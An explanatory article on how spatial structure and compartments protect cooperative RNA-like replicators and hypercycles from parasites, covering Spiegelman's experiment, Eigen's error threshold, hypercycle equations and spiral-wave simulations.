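# How spatial structure and compartments protect cooperative replicators from parasites

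## What is a replicator parasite, and why does it win when everything is mixed?

A replicator parasite is a molecule or program that multiplies with the help of others and gives no help in return. The concept comes from research on the origin of life, where the puzzle is how the first molecules that copied one another survived once parasites appeared among them. Self-copying computer programs raise the same problem. Most proposed solutions rely on structure. Molecules on a surface meet only their neighbours, and molecules inside a droplet or a cell meet only one another. Researchers compare these solutions with a well-mixed population, in which every member is equally likely to meet every other. In a well-mixed population, a parasite that multiplies faster than its helpers takes over, and then everything dies out.

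### Templates, replicases and parasites

A replicator is anything that multiplies by being copied and passes its differences on to the copies. The standard example is RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit called bases. The order of the bases is the information passed from one generation to the next. During copying, one RNA chain acts as the template, and a new chain grows along it base by base. Copying at any useful speed also needs a catalyst, a molecule that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. A catalyst that copies other molecules is called a replicase. Present-day replicases are proteins, but RNA can also act as a catalyst, and is then called a ribozyme. According to the RNA world hypothesis, early RNA molecules both stored information and copied one another before DNA and proteins existed.

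A replicase of this kind copies any suitable template it meets, so its work benefits other molecules. Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016), in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, call this altruistic. A replicase cannot serve as a template while it is copying another molecule, and *Evolutionary Conflict Leads to Innovation* concludes that selection therefore favours less active catalysts. Colizzi and Hogeweg saw this in a simulated population on a grid, where they let mutation alter the rate at which replicators bind one another to copy. With no parasites present, the rate fell to about 0.05, which was just above the death rate of 0.03 and the minimum the population needed to survive. The population survived at that rate on the grid but went extinct when the researchers mixed it.

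The parasite is the extreme case, an RNA that never copies others and may be a better template than the replicase itself. Mutation constantly produces such molecules, because a change can ruin a molecule's catalytic part but leave intact the part that a replicase recognises. *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles* treats their appearance as inevitable. Parasites occupy the replicases and use up nutrients, often until no replicator of either kind remains.

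### Spiegelman's experiment

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) gave the classic demonstration of what selection does to a molecule that only has to multiply, in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They took RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes as RNA, and put it in a test tube with purified Qβ replicase and a supply of bases. They let copying run for 20 minutes at 35°C, then moved 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture into a new tube with fresh replicase and bases. They made 74 such transfers in all, gradually cutting the time in each tube to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes, so that the molecules that finished copying first supplied most of the RNA for the next tube.

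Inside a bacterium, the viral RNA needs its genes for the virus's coat and for parts of the replicase. In the tube, it needed only the stretches that the replicase recognises. After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer yielded RNA that could produce a virus. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length. This short variant took up bases 2.6 times as fast as the full genome, and since each new molecule needed only 17% as many bases, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast. Random fragments of the viral RNA cannot complete a round of copying, so the variant was more than a random fragment.

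Shorter replicators also have an advantage in software. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started a simulation with a hand-designed program that copies other programs and occasionally makes a mistake. Short parasites appeared almost immediately and multiplied faster than the original because they took less time to copy.

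### The error threshold

Copying errors put a separate limit on length, which the chemist Manfred Eigen described in 1971. Suppose that a replicase copies each base correctly with probability q, so that 1 − q is the error rate per base. A chain of L bases then comes out perfect with probability q^L (q multiplied by itself L times). Call the original sequence the master, and let σ be the ratio of its copying rate to the average copying rate of its mutants. The master holds its place only if it yields perfect copies faster than the mutants multiply, which requires σq^L > 1. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln q is very close to 1 − q when errors are rare, gives the greatest length that selection can preserve:

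L ≈ ln σ / (1 − q)

With an error rate of 1% and σ = 10, ln σ is about 2.3 and the limit is about 230 bases. At that length only one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels the master's tenfold advantage. In a longer chain, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them, and the master disappears among its mutants even though it copies faster than they do. Increasing σ helps little because the limit depends on its logarithm. To double the limit to 460 bases, the master would have to copy a hundred times as fast as its mutants. Halving the error rate would also double the limit. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, assume a smaller advantage, with σ of about 2.7 (ln σ = 1), and arrive at a limit of 100 bases.

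Accurate copying seems to need a molecule longer than the 100-base limit. The biologist John Maynard Smith guessed that it takes 2,000 base pairs or more. Hubai and Kun (2016), in *Maximal gene number maintainable by stochastic correction*, use the example of a ribozyme that is roughly 200 bases long, already over the limit, yet can only copy stretches of up to 98 bases. Eigen's paradox is that early life needed a long genome to copy itself accurately, but could not have had a long genome without accurate copying.

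Later work has raised the limit. Many mutations leave a ribozyme's folded shape and function unharmed, and Hubai and Kun cite calculations that allow for this and find that functional ribozymes about ten times as long can be maintained at the same error rate. Exchange of segments between molecules and the tendency of copying to slow down after a wrong base may each add another 30% or so. Even then, they judge that a genome able to run a primitive metabolism would be too long to maintain as a single chain.

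That is why theorists turned to groups of short replicators. If each chain can hold 230 bases, nine of them can carry a 2,000-base message while each stays below its own error threshold. But nine separate replicators compete. Szilágyi and colleagues calculate that when two replicators grow exponentially at rates r₁ and r₂, the ratio of their numbers changes by a factor of e^((r₁ − r₂)t) over a time t. Any lasting difference in rate, however small, therefore eliminates the slower one and its information. The set survives only if something links its members' growth. Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle, a closed ring in which each replicator helps to copy the next. A molecule that receives help but gives none can exploit any such arrangement.

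### A replicase and a parasite in one pool

In Spiegelman's tubes, the experimenters supplied the replicase. Neither the full genome nor the shortened one made any, so losing the replicase genes did not harm the population, and copying continued. The outcome changes when the replicase is itself one of the replicators in the mixture.

The simplest model of that case has two equations. Let R be the amount of replicase and P the amount of parasite, each as a fraction of the most that the environment can hold, and let E = 1 − R − P be the free space. Then

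dR/dt = aR²E − dR

dP/dt = bRPE − dP

The left-hand sides are rates of change over time. Copying a replicase requires two replicases to meet, one as copier and one as template, which in a well-mixed population happens in proportion to R × R. Replicases and parasites meet in proportion to R × P. The constants a and b give the speed at which replicases and parasites, respectively, are copied. Both kinds of molecule decay at rate d, and without replicase the parasite can only decay.

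Without parasites (P = 0), the replicase can persist at the amount where copying balances decay, aRE = d. If a is 6.25 times d, for instance, it fills 80% of the available space, provided it starts above 20%. If it starts below 20%, the molecules meet too rarely to replace those that decay, and the population dies out even without parasites.

Now add a little parasite. Dividing each equation by the amount on its left gives the growth rate per molecule, aRE − d for the replicase and bRE − d for the parasite. Subtracting the first from the second gives the rate at which the logarithm of their ratio changes:

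d ln(P/R)/dt = (b − a)RE

Decay has dropped out, because it removes both kinds equally fast. R and E are positive, so the direction depends only on b − a. If the replicase copies the parasite faster than it copies its own kind, the parasite's share rises at every moment, whatever the mixture. Making the parasite rarer at the start does not reverse this. A parasite with b below a fades away by the same rule. (If the two decay at different rates, the difference adds to the right-hand side, and a sturdier parasite can gain without any advantage in copying.)

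b is likely to exceed a, partly because parasites tend to be shorter, as Spiegelman's variant was. Colizzi and Hogeweg add that a parasite can evolve to bind replicases more readily, and that once bound it is always the template, whereas a replicase spends part of its time copying others. In experiments with Qβ replicase, Matsumura, Kun and colleagues isolated a parasite that replicated 1.46 times as fast as the useful RNA it came from (*Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, 2016).

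A rising share does not by itself prove that the replicase dies out, since in principle the two might coexist with the parasite far ahead. A short calculation rules that out. Let I be the running total of RE from the start up to time t, and let R₀ and P₀ be the starting amounts. The growth rates per molecule then add up to

ln R = ln R₀ + aI − d·t

ln P = ln P₀ + bI − d·t

The parasite can never fill more than the whole space, so P is at most 1 and ln P at most 0. The second line therefore caps I at (d·t − ln P₀)/b. Putting that cap into the first line gives

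ln R ≤ ln R₀ − (a/b) ln P₀ − (1 − a/b)d·t

When b is greater than a, the last term makes the right-hand side fall without limit, and the replicase shrinks towards zero at least exponentially. With b = 1.5a, its long-run rate of decline is at least a third of the decay rate. Once there is too little replicase to keep bRE above d, the parasite declines too, and it also goes extinct because nothing is left to copy it. *On the Origin of DNA Genomes* describes the same outcome for well-mixed replicators in general and attributes it to overexploitation of the catalysts.

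If one molecule in 1,000 is a parasite and the ratio of parasite to replicase grows 1.5-fold in each round of copying, the ratio after n rounds is 1.5ⁿ/999. The parasite's share is 0.8% after five rounds, 5.5% after ten and 30% after fifteen. It reaches 49.7% after 17 rounds, passes one half during the 18th and exceeds 90% after 23. A test that detects only shares above 5% would miss the parasite for the first nine rounds, about half the time the parasite takes to become the majority.

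The example keeps the parasite's gain per round constant, but in the equations the gain shrinks as the replicase runs out, so the example describes the parasite's rise better than the final collapse. A gain of 1.5-fold per round is also modest, because a difference in copying speed compounds within a round. If the slower molecule multiplies a thousandfold in one round of exponential growth, a molecule with a growth rate 1.46 times as high increases about 24-fold relative to it.

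### Stopping a takeover and delaying it

A structure stops a parasite takeover if the cooperators persist for as long as the structure lasts, and only delays it if they still vanish later. Matsumura and colleagues saw a delay. In one undivided volume, their useful RNA had disappeared by round 4. When they spread the molecules over about a million droplets in each round, then pooled all the droplets without selecting among them, the RNA lasted until about round 7.

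No structure can prevent a takeover for ever, because no finite population lasts for ever, even without parasites. Jagers and Zuyev (2020) prove this in *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct*, using two assumptions. The first is that the population does not grow on average when its size is at or above a carrying capacity K. The second is that the next change in size always has at least some fixed probability ε of being a single death. The population must then keep returning below K, and each time there is a chance of at least ε^(K−1) that an unbroken run of deaths takes it to zero, so it eventually goes extinct.

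Extinction can take a very long time, however. If ε is one quarter and K is 11, the chance of such a run is at least about one in a million on each return; if K is 21, it is at least about one in a trillion. Extinction can also happen by less direct routes, so these figures do not give the expected lifetime. But Jagers and Zuyev show that the time to extinction can grow exponentially with K, for example when the population's average growth below capacity stays above some fixed positive amount and single changes in size are bounded. In *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations*, Hamza, Jagers and Klebaner (2014) reach a similar result for a broad class of populations. They conclude that a population of millions that escapes early extinction will last an enormous number of generations.

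The practical test is therefore whether the cooperators survive for the time scale of interest, which may be a few days for a laboratory culture and many millions of years for the origin of life. How survival time changes with the size of the system also matters. In the well-mixed example, a single parasite among 1,000 molecules needs 18 rounds to become the majority and a single parasite among a million needs 35, so a thousandfold larger population delays the takeover by 17 rounds. The delay may be shorter, since a larger population also produces new parasites more often. Where cooperators recover whenever chance makes them scarce, the results on finite populations suggest that the same increase in size could extend their survival beyond any time scale that matters. Experiments rarely run long enough to measure such a lifetime directly, but they can show whether the parasite's share keeps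 rising from round to round or settles at a level to which it returns after a disturbance.

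## What is a hypercycle, and how does a parasite destroy it?

Eigen proposed the hypercycle in 1971 and developed it with Schuster over the following decade. It is a closed ring of short replicators that would otherwise compete, in which each member helps the next replicate. In a small ring, this help stops the members from driving one another out. In a well-mixed population, however, the hypercycle has no defence against a parasite that gets more help from a member than the next member in the ring does.

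### The purpose of the ring

Eigen and Schuster (1982), in *Stages of Emerging Life*, also arrived at a limit of about 100 bases for early replicators. If the first system for making proteins from RNA instructions used four amino acids, it would have needed at least four such molecules. Four closely related mutants of one sequence might have coexisted for a while. But once the system produced a catalyst that sped up copying, the copying rates would have changed, and nothing would have kept the four in proportion. Eigen and Schuster therefore wanted a link between the molecules that would regulate their amounts from within the system.

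In their original scheme, each RNA encoded a protein, and that protein helped copy the next RNA. The discovery of ribozymes removed the need for the protein, as Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016) explain in *Hypercycle*. Either way, the helper is a catalyst, so when member 1 helps member 2, the reaction is R₁ + R₂ → R₁ + 2R₂. Szilágyi and colleagues warn that hypercycles are commonly confused with cycles in which each molecule turns into the next.

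Such links produce cooperation only under two conditions. First, Eigen and Schuster show that with two members, each must help the other more than it helps itself, or one displaces the other. Second, the mixture must be concentrated. Molecules have to meet to help each other, and they rarely do in a dilute solution. Any copying that happens without help then matters more, and the members go back to competing.

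### The equation and its behaviour

Picture a vessel with a steady supply of building blocks and an overflow that removes surplus molecules. Let xᵢ be member i's share of the molecules in a ring of n members. If no member can multiply without help, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(kᵢxᵢ₋₁ − φ)

where x₀ means xₙ, because the ring is closed. The constant kᵢ measures how fast member i multiplies for a given amount of its helper. The term φ is the overflow. It equals the total output of new molecules, k₁x₁xₙ + k₂x₂x₁ + … + kₙxₙxₙ₋₁, so the shares always add up to one. It removes the same fraction of every member.

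All members hold steady when every kᵢxᵢ₋₁ equals φ. If every k is 1, each member has a share of 1/n and φ is also 1/n. To see whether the ring returns to this state after a small disturbance, let uᵢ be the difference between member i's share and 1/n. These differences add up to zero, so φ does not change to first order and the equation reduces to duᵢ/dt = uᵢ₋₁/n. Each member's surplus or deficit therefore drives that of the next, and the disturbance travels round the ring as a set of waves. The wave that fades most slowly, or grows fastest, changes in size at the rate cos(2π/n)/n. That rate is −1/2 for two members and −1/6 for three, so disturbances fade. For four it is zero, and the ring returns to its steady state only slowly, through smaller terms that this calculation leaves out. For five it is about +0.06, so the disturbance grows.

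This agrees with what Szilágyi and colleagues describe for rings with equal rates. The members' shares settle at fixed values in rings of two, three or four, and oscillate indefinitely in rings of five or more.

In an infinite population, the oscillation does no harm because a member's share can become extremely small and still recover. A real population is finite, so a member whose share gets too small can die out. If the share drops to one in 10,000, a vessel of a million molecules still holds about 100 copies, but a vessel of 1,000 will usually hold none. The next member then has no helper, and the whole ring fails. Szostak and colleagues report that Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund argued for this reason that a hypercycle can maintain at most four members in practice. Four members of 100 bases each total 400 bases, far short of the 2,000 that Maynard Smith guessed accurate copying would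 need.

Copying errors limit the ring as well. Suppose that a member can also copy itself unaided at a rate A, that help adds K times the helper's share, and that a whole member comes out correct with probability Q. Suppose also that faulty copies multiply at rate A but receive no help. The ring can then hold its place only if

n < Q²K / (4A(1 − Q))

Szilágyi and colleagues give this limit, from work by Silvestre and Fontanari, in units where K is 1. With an error rate of 1% per base, a member of 100 bases is copied correctly 37% of the time. If K is 100 times A, the ring can then have five members. Shorter members allow a larger ring, but each carries less of the message. The message's total length cannot exceed K/(4A) divided by the error rate per base, however many members share it. In this example, the maximum is 2,500 bases. Even this limit assumes that faulty copies get no help, so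 it doesn't account for parasites, which are faulty copies that do get help.

### How a parasite takes over

Suppose that member j, which should help member j + 1, also helps a parasite that helps nobody. Let p be the parasite's share and kₚ the rate at which it multiplies for a given amount of member j. Then

dp/dt = p(kₚxⱼ − φ)

Subtracting member j + 1's growth rate per molecule from the parasite's removes the overflow, just as the same step removed decay in the model of one replicase and one parasite:

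d ln(p/xⱼ₊₁)/dt = (kₚ − kⱼ₊₁)xⱼ

As long as any of member j remains, the sign depends only on the two constants. If the parasite is a better target for member j's help than member j + 1 is, the ratio of parasite to member j + 1 rises continuously, however rare the parasite is at first. If the parasite is a poorer target, the ratio falls, and if the two are equally good, it changes only by chance.

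Help makes the members grow faster than exponentially, but the equation shows that a parasite drawing on the same help as member j + 1 shares in this faster growth. Szostak and colleagues also report an argument that parasites pose no threat because of the members' faster growth. This argument holds only for parasites that are poorer targets than member j + 1 or receive no help.

Take a ring of three members with every k equal to 1, and let a parasite with kₚ = 1.2 draw help from member 1. The parasite competes with member 2 for that help. Start with equal shares of the three members and one parasite for every 1,000 copies of each. Because the three members obey identical equations and start equal, their shares stay equal. Call this common share x. The overflow is 3x² + 1.2px, and since 3x + p = 1, each member's growth rate works out as

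x − φ = −0.2px

All three members therefore shrink from the moment the parasite appears, although it competes directly with only one of them. Let s be the ratio p/x. The ratio equation gives ds/dt = 0.2s/(3 + s), and its solution is

3 ln(s/s₀) + s − s₀ = 0.2t

where s₀ is the starting ratio of 0.001 and t is the time. The course of the takeover follows:

| Time | Share of each member | Parasite's share | New copies per molecule per unit of time |
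|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 0.03% | 0.33 |
| 109 | 25% | 25% | 0.26 |
| 135 | 16.7% | 50% | 0.18 |
| 288 | 3.3% | 90% | 0.04 |
| 1,674 | 0.33% | 99% | 0.004 |

The parasite takes 109 units of time to become as common as each member of the hypercycle, but only 26 more to make up half the population. Its takeover then slows because it has displaced the members that sustain copying.

In these equations the members dwindle but never reach zero. In a vessel of 3,000 molecules, though, a share of 0.33% is only ten copies, and chance can easily eliminate a member that rare. If member 2 disappears first, member 3 has no helper, and the overflow carries away its copies without replacement. Member 1 depends on member 3, so it declines next. The parasite keeps multiplying until member 1 is gone.

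The equations leave out the breakdown of molecules, and including it makes the population collapse sooner. If 5% of the molecules decay in each unit of time, copying is already slower than decay by the time the parasite makes up 90% of the population, so the whole population is shrinking.

A hypercycle needs new members to grow, so it cannot protect itself by keeping out every mutant. According to Szostak and colleagues, a mutant can join between members j and j + 1 if it is a better target for member j's help than member j + 1 is, and if it helps member j + 1 better than member j does. A mutant that meets the first condition but gives no help is the parasite that takes over.

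### Short-cut mutants

A ring can also lose members to a mutant that does help, but helps the wrong one. Take a ring of four in which member 1 normally helps member 2. Suppose that a mutation spreads through member 1, so that it also helps member 3, with strength κ. If the normal links all have strength k, the ratio of member 3 to the bypassed member 2 changes as follows:

d ln(x₃/x₂)/dt = kx₂ + (κ − k)x₁

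When κ is at least as large as k, the right-hand side is positive as long as any of member 2 remains. Member 2 keeps falling behind until it disappears, leaving a ring of three that runs from 1 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. If the new link is weaker than the old one, all four members can persist at equilibrium.

The shorter ring still copies itself, but it has lost the information member 2 carried. Szilágyi and colleagues expect repeated short cuts to produce shorter and shorter rings. The mutation must first become common, however, and the new link gives the mutant no advantage, because every copy of member 1 gets the same help from member 4. The mutant spreads by chance, or because it is also a better target for that help.

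It is less clear how often short cuts succeed when molecules interact only with their neighbours. Szilágyi and colleagues conclude that short-cut mutants still win on a surface. Stephan-Otto Attolini and Stadler (2004), in *Evolving Towards the Hypercycle*, simulated an eight-member ring on a grid, and the shorter ring took over in only a few runs. In their model, each RNA's folded shape determined how well it multiplied and helped other members. When the ring drove out a short-cut mutant, the mutant's accumulated improvements were lost, and any new short-cut mutant had to start over against members that had kept improving. Models that give the mutant fixed, favourable rates from the start omit this handicap.

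### Maynard Smith's objection

Maynard Smith pointed out in 1979 that natural selection within a mixed population does not maintain altruistic help, and the hypercycle's vulnerability to parasites is one example of this weakness.

The equation shows why. If a mutant of member i is a better target than the normal version, its k is higher than kᵢ, and it gains on the normal version at a rate equal to the difference between the two values multiplied by xᵢ₋₁. If the mutant is instead a better helper, member i + 1 multiplies faster. Some of that benefit returns around the ring as extra help from member i − 1, but the mutant and the normal version receive it equally, so their ratio does not change.

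The better helper therefore has no advantage, and any reduction in its own replication eliminates it. Suppose that a mutant in the three-member ring gives twice as much help but is a 1% poorer target. If each member has a one-third share, the ratio of mutant to normal halves about every 208 units of time. If the mutant instead gives no help but is a 1% better target, the ratio doubles over the same interval.

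In 1982, Eigen and Schuster distinguished mutations that make an RNA a better target from mutations that improve the protein it encodes. They accepted that in a well-mixed solution the improved protein does not specifically favour the RNA that encodes it. Slow diffusion would keep some of the benefit near its source, but they judged this effect too weak and turned to compartments.

Competition between whole rings does not solve the problem either, because a ring gains a large advantage just from being common. If ring l has a total amount Cₗ and efficiency qₗ, its growth rate per molecule is qₗCₗ minus the overflow. A new ring that starts at one thousandth of the established ring's amount can therefore gain on it only if it is more than a thousand times as efficient. Eigen and Schuster called such outcomes "once for ever" decisions and suggested that they might explain why all life shares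 one genetic code. The same advantage prevents a ring of better helpers from replacing an established ring of worse ones.

### The dispute over packages

Carsten Bresch, Ursula Niesert and Dietmar Harnasch argued in 1980 that if compartments are necessary anyway, the ring may not be needed. They proposed enclosing the genes in small packages, with a single replicase that copies every RNA carrying a common recognition site. Niesert, Harnasch and Bresch restated the objection to the hypercycle in *Origin of Life Between Scylla and Charybdis* (1981). Each RNA in the ring must encode a specific helper for the next member and be a target for the previous member's helper, and some must also take part in making proteins. Selection improves an RNA only as a target. In a package, however, an RNA that improves the shared replicase helps its package leave more descendants.

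Manfred Eigen, William Gardiner and Peter Schuster replied in the same year that compartments assist the hypercycle but do not replace it. Eigen and Schuster explained why two years later. When a compartment divides and its genes are shared out at random, some daughters lack one of the genes and die. Others receive a full set that includes harmful mutations. To offset these losses, compartments must multiply much faster than the same molecules would need to in an open solution, and the limit on copying errors becomes stricter. Compartments must also take in building blocks, release waste and time their division to match the copying inside. Eigen and Schuster concluded that compartments arose "as soon as necessary, but as late as possible".

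Bresch's group had already found part of this problem in their own model. Niesert and colleagues simulated packages that copied a fixed number of randomly chosen RNAs, divided their contents at random and died if they lacked a gene. One package in 20 died by accident, and one copy in 200 carried a mutation that killed the package. Packages kept losing genes by chance if they made too few copies between divisions, and accumulated parasites and lethal mutations if they made too many.

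Packages with two genes could survive for 1,000 generations when up to 35% of copies turned into parasites. With three genes the limit was 20%, and with five it was 9%. Niesert and colleagues assumed that an early replicase reduced errors at most tenfold, from about 2% per base to 0.2%, and concluded that life could not have started with more than three genes. Their figures support the three-gene limit for RNAs of 100 bases but allow a fourth gene for RNAs of 50 bases.

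Bresch's main claim has held up. Szathmáry and László Demeter later simulated competing genes in dividing compartments, and Szostak and colleagues report that the compartments kept the genes together without any ring. Further work found that harmful mutations hurt enclosed hypercycles more than simple packages. Eigen's point about random division is correct, but it applies equally to an enclosed hypercycle, since a daughter compartment that lacks one member of the ring also dies. Unlike simple packages, the ring regulates the amounts of its members between divisions, but each of its links is a separate form of help that a parasite can exploit.

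Eigen was also right that packaging does not remove the error threshold. Three packaged genes of 100 bases each carry less information than a four-member hypercycle, and neither comes near 2,000 bases. *The information capacity of hypercycles* (2008) still treats hypercycles and packaging as rival ways of imposing cooperation, the first through the pattern of help among members and the second by requiring each viable package to contain every gene. Szilágyi and colleagues call the hypercycle evolutionarily unstable and recommend abandoning it. The equations support their view for well-mixed populations.

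### Cooperating ribozyme fragments

In 2012, Nilesh Vaidya, Niles Lehman and colleagues tested cooperation between real RNA molecules. They used a ribozyme from the bacterium *Azoarcus* that can reassemble itself when cut into fragments. It uses a sequence of three bases to recognise which pieces to join. By changing that sequence and its targets, the researchers made some versions that assembled copies of themselves and others that assembled one another. On their own, the self-assembling versions grew faster. When the researchers mixed the two kinds, the cooperative networks did better and drew the self-assembling versions into their reactions. Chemistry World's *Ribozymes that cooperate outdo autocatalytic rivals* reports that in one of the more complex mixtures, the share of self-assembling ribozymes fell from 33% after one hour to 25% after eight.

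The experiment showed that cooperative RNA networks can form and outgrow molecules that help only themselves. As Szostak and colleagues emphasise, it did not produce a hypercycle, because the ribozymes joined fragments. In a hypercycle, each member must be a template from which new copies grow base by base, so that its mutations pass to its descendants. The experiment also did not test the takeover described above, because the self-assembling ribozymes catalysed their own assembly and were therefore competitors rather than parasites. Researchers also disagree about whether the networks evolved. Lehman said that their structure and interactions were evolving, but Phil Holliger, who studies the evolution of artificial genetic polymers, told Chemistry World that they developed over time without evolving.

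## How do spiral waves keep parasites out of a hypercycle?

The equations that predict parasites will destroy a hypercycle assume that a parasite can reach its helper anywhere in the vessel. On a mineral surface, a molecule meets only its neighbours. Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg, theoretical biologists at Utrecht University, simulated a hypercycle with this restriction in *Spiral Wave Structure in Pre-biotic Evolution* (1991). The members formed rotating spirals that could drive out even parasites that received more help than any member did, though later work found limits to this protection.

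### The cellular automaton

Boerlijst and Hogeweg used a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change state by rules that look only at nearby squares. Each square is empty or holds one molecule. Complexity Explorables, a website of interactive simulations, reproduces the model with four kinds of event:

- A molecule decays and leaves its square empty.
- A molecule moves to an empty square next to it.
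- A molecule copies itself into an empty square next to it, at a low basic rate.
- A molecule copies itself faster if the member that helps it is a neighbour.

Competition for empty squares takes the place of the overflow in the well-mixed model.

Altmeyer, Wilke and Martinetz give explicit probabilities for a similar automaton in *How fast do structures emerge in hypercycle-systems?* A molecule decays with probability 0.1 when its turn comes. It fills a neighbouring empty square with probability 0.05 without help and 0.9 with it. Suppose an empty square borders one molecule that has help and one that doesn't. The chance that at least one of them fills the square is 1 − (0.1 × 0.95), or 90.5%, and the helped molecule is 18 times as likely as the other to fill it.

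### From ring to spiral

The members start out scattered at random on the grid. Where member 2 lies next to member 1, its helper, it multiplies quickly and fills the squares that open up as member 1 decays. Member 3 then spreads into member 2's patch in the same way, and member 4 follows. Each member forms a band that advances into the band of its helper. A given place on the grid therefore holds the members in turn, much as the members of a well-mixed ring of five or more peak one after another.

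A band that spanned the grid would just sweep across it, but some bands end inside the grid. Around such an end, all the members lie side by side in order, like slices of a cake. Each slice advances into its helper's slice, so the slices turn about the point where they meet. Further out, the bands lag behind and wind into a spiral.

Altmeyer and colleagues started one simulation with six members arranged in triangles, which turned into a single rotating spiral. When the simulation started from a random arrangement, a rough pattern of spirals had formed after about 120 time steps and changed only slowly up to step 9,000. About one in five of a molecule's neighbours was then its helper, regardless of the number of members, compared with one in nine in a random mixture of nine members.

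Hogeweg's lecture notes, *Prebiotic evolution* (2025), report that a hypercycle needs at least about five members to form stable spirals, and that a ring of four forms chaotic waves instead.

### What happens to a parasite

New waves start at the core of the spiral and travel outwards. Bands coming from the inside soon replace the molecules outside the core, whose descendants can therefore survive only by moving further out. Only the core stays in place, and Hogeweg notes that in the long run it produces all the offspring in the spiral.

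Suppose a parasite arises some way from the core and competes with member 3 for help from member 2. It advances outwards into member 2's band, as member 3 would have done. Member 4, which follows, slows down because the parasite has taken the place of its helper, member 3. This leaves a gap for healthy bands to fill. The parasite travels outwards with its wave until it reaches the edge of the spiral, where it runs out of member 2 and disappears. *Spatial Models of Prebiotic Evolution*, by Scheuring, Czárán and colleagues, describes the same sequence.

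To hold its position, the parasite would have to survive until the next band of member 2 arrived from the inside. Four other bands pass first in a ring of six, seven in a ring of nine, and only one, member 1, in a ring of three. If each band takes ten time steps to pass and a tenth of the parasites decay in each step, 1.5% of them are left when member 2 returns in the ring of six, 0.06% in the ring of nine, and 35% in the ring of three. These figures ignore copying without help, which would leave somewhat more.

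In the Complexity Explorables simulation, parasites in a ring of three members grow into the pattern, leave empty squares behind them and eventually kill everything. In rings of six or nine, they usually fail to spread. Stephan-Otto Attolini and Stadler cite earlier work in which rings needed at least six members to resist parasites, which quickly destroyed rings of three to five. A ring of five may therefore form spirals without getting much protection from them.

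A parasite that arises in the core is far more dangerous than one further out, because no wave comes from further inside to push it out. If it displaces a member there, it breaks the ring at the only place that renews the spiral, so the outer bands travel away and nothing replaces them. Waves from a neighbouring spiral can take over the empty area, as long as the parasite does not reach that spiral's core too. If there was only one spiral, the hypercycle dies out.

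### Competition between spirals

Waves from neighbouring spirals cancel where they meet, because each runs out of helpers to advance into. Suppose that the waves of both spirals travel at speed v, and that the faster spiral sends one out every T₁ time steps and the slower every T₂. The waves cancel in pairs, so the line where they meet must move towards the slower spiral at a speed of

v(T₂ − T₁)/(T₂ + T₁)

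If the two spirals have periods of 90 and 100 steps, the line between them moves at one nineteenth of the wave speed. It keeps moving until it reaches the slower spiral's core, and the faster spiral then takes over the whole area.

Spirals therefore compete as units, and this can favour molecules that decay early. Boerlijst and Hogeweg (1995), in *Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions*, describe how each wave rises sharply when help arrives, then subsides slowly as its molecules decay, which delays the next member because it needs empty squares. If the molecules in the core decay sooner, the next member can move in sooner and the spiral turns faster. A short lifespan is a disadvantage in a well-mixed vessel, but here it can spread across the grid along with the spiral. Lifespans cannot shorten indefinitely, because molecules that decay before they can copy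 themselves cannot sustain a wave.

Hogeweg lists giving help as another trait that spirals favour. Maynard Smith had objected that a better helper gains no advantage over the normal version of the same member, and this is still true while the two compete inside one core. But a core holds few molecules, so the better helper can take it over by chance. The whole spiral then descends from the better helper, and if this makes the spiral rotate any faster, it can displace other spirals. With spirals, an established hypercycle also loses the overwhelming advantage of numbers it has in a well-mixed vessel, because a faster spiral can start in one small area and expand.

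### The objection from continuous models

Cronhjort and Blomberg (1994) found the opposite in *Hypercycles versus Parasites in a Two Dimensional Partial Differential Equations Model*. They modelled concentrations that vary smoothly across the surface instead of individual molecules. The hypercycle still formed spirals, but parasites killed it. A hypercycle divided into separate clusters could survive.

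Boerlijst and Hogeweg used a model of this continuous type in 1995. Without the extra terms that were the subject of that work, it reads

∂xᵢ/∂t = xᵢ[(1 − S)(r + kxᵢ₋₁) − d] + D∇²xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the concentration of member i at one point, and S is the total concentration of all members there, so 1 − S is the free space. The constants r, k and d stand for unaided copying, help and decay. The last term describes diffusion, which evens out differences between neighbouring points at a rate set by D.

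In equations with diffusion, as in the well-mixed equations, a concentration can become tiny but never reaches zero. If 1,000 parasites lose their helper and 5% of them decay per unit of time, the equation still gives about 0.05 of a molecule after 200 units. This remnant can grow again when the helper returns, and diffusion carries some of it towards the core. On a grid of individual molecules, the last parasite has almost certainly decayed by 200 units, which ends the outbreak.

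This difference explains much of the conflict between the results, although the two models also handle movement and copying differently. The automaton is more realistic in treating molecules as whole numbers, but it lets each molecule interact with only a handful of neighbours. Where thousands of molecules are within reach of one another, small remnants of a parasite persist much longer, and the continuous equation describes the system better.

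Accounts of the dispute vary. Scheuring and colleagues write that a continuous model by Cronhjort and Blomberg differed from the automaton only quantitatively. In lecture notes, Hogeweg acknowledges the objection that hypercycles in continuous models do not resist parasites, but says this is not why spirals fail to solve the error-threshold problem.

### Gradients and clusters

In *Spatial gradients enhance persistence of hypercycles*, Hogeweg and Boerlijst (1995) answered the objection with their own continuous model, in which the decay rate varied across the surface. Spirals turned faster in some regions than in others and drifted towards the fastest region. When the decay rate changed evenly outwards from a centre, one spiral stayed where rotation was fastest. If the difference in decay rate was large enough, this spiral's waves broke up near the periphery, and the broken ends formed new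 spirals. The waves probably broke up because slowly decaying molecules cannot clear the space between such frequent waves.

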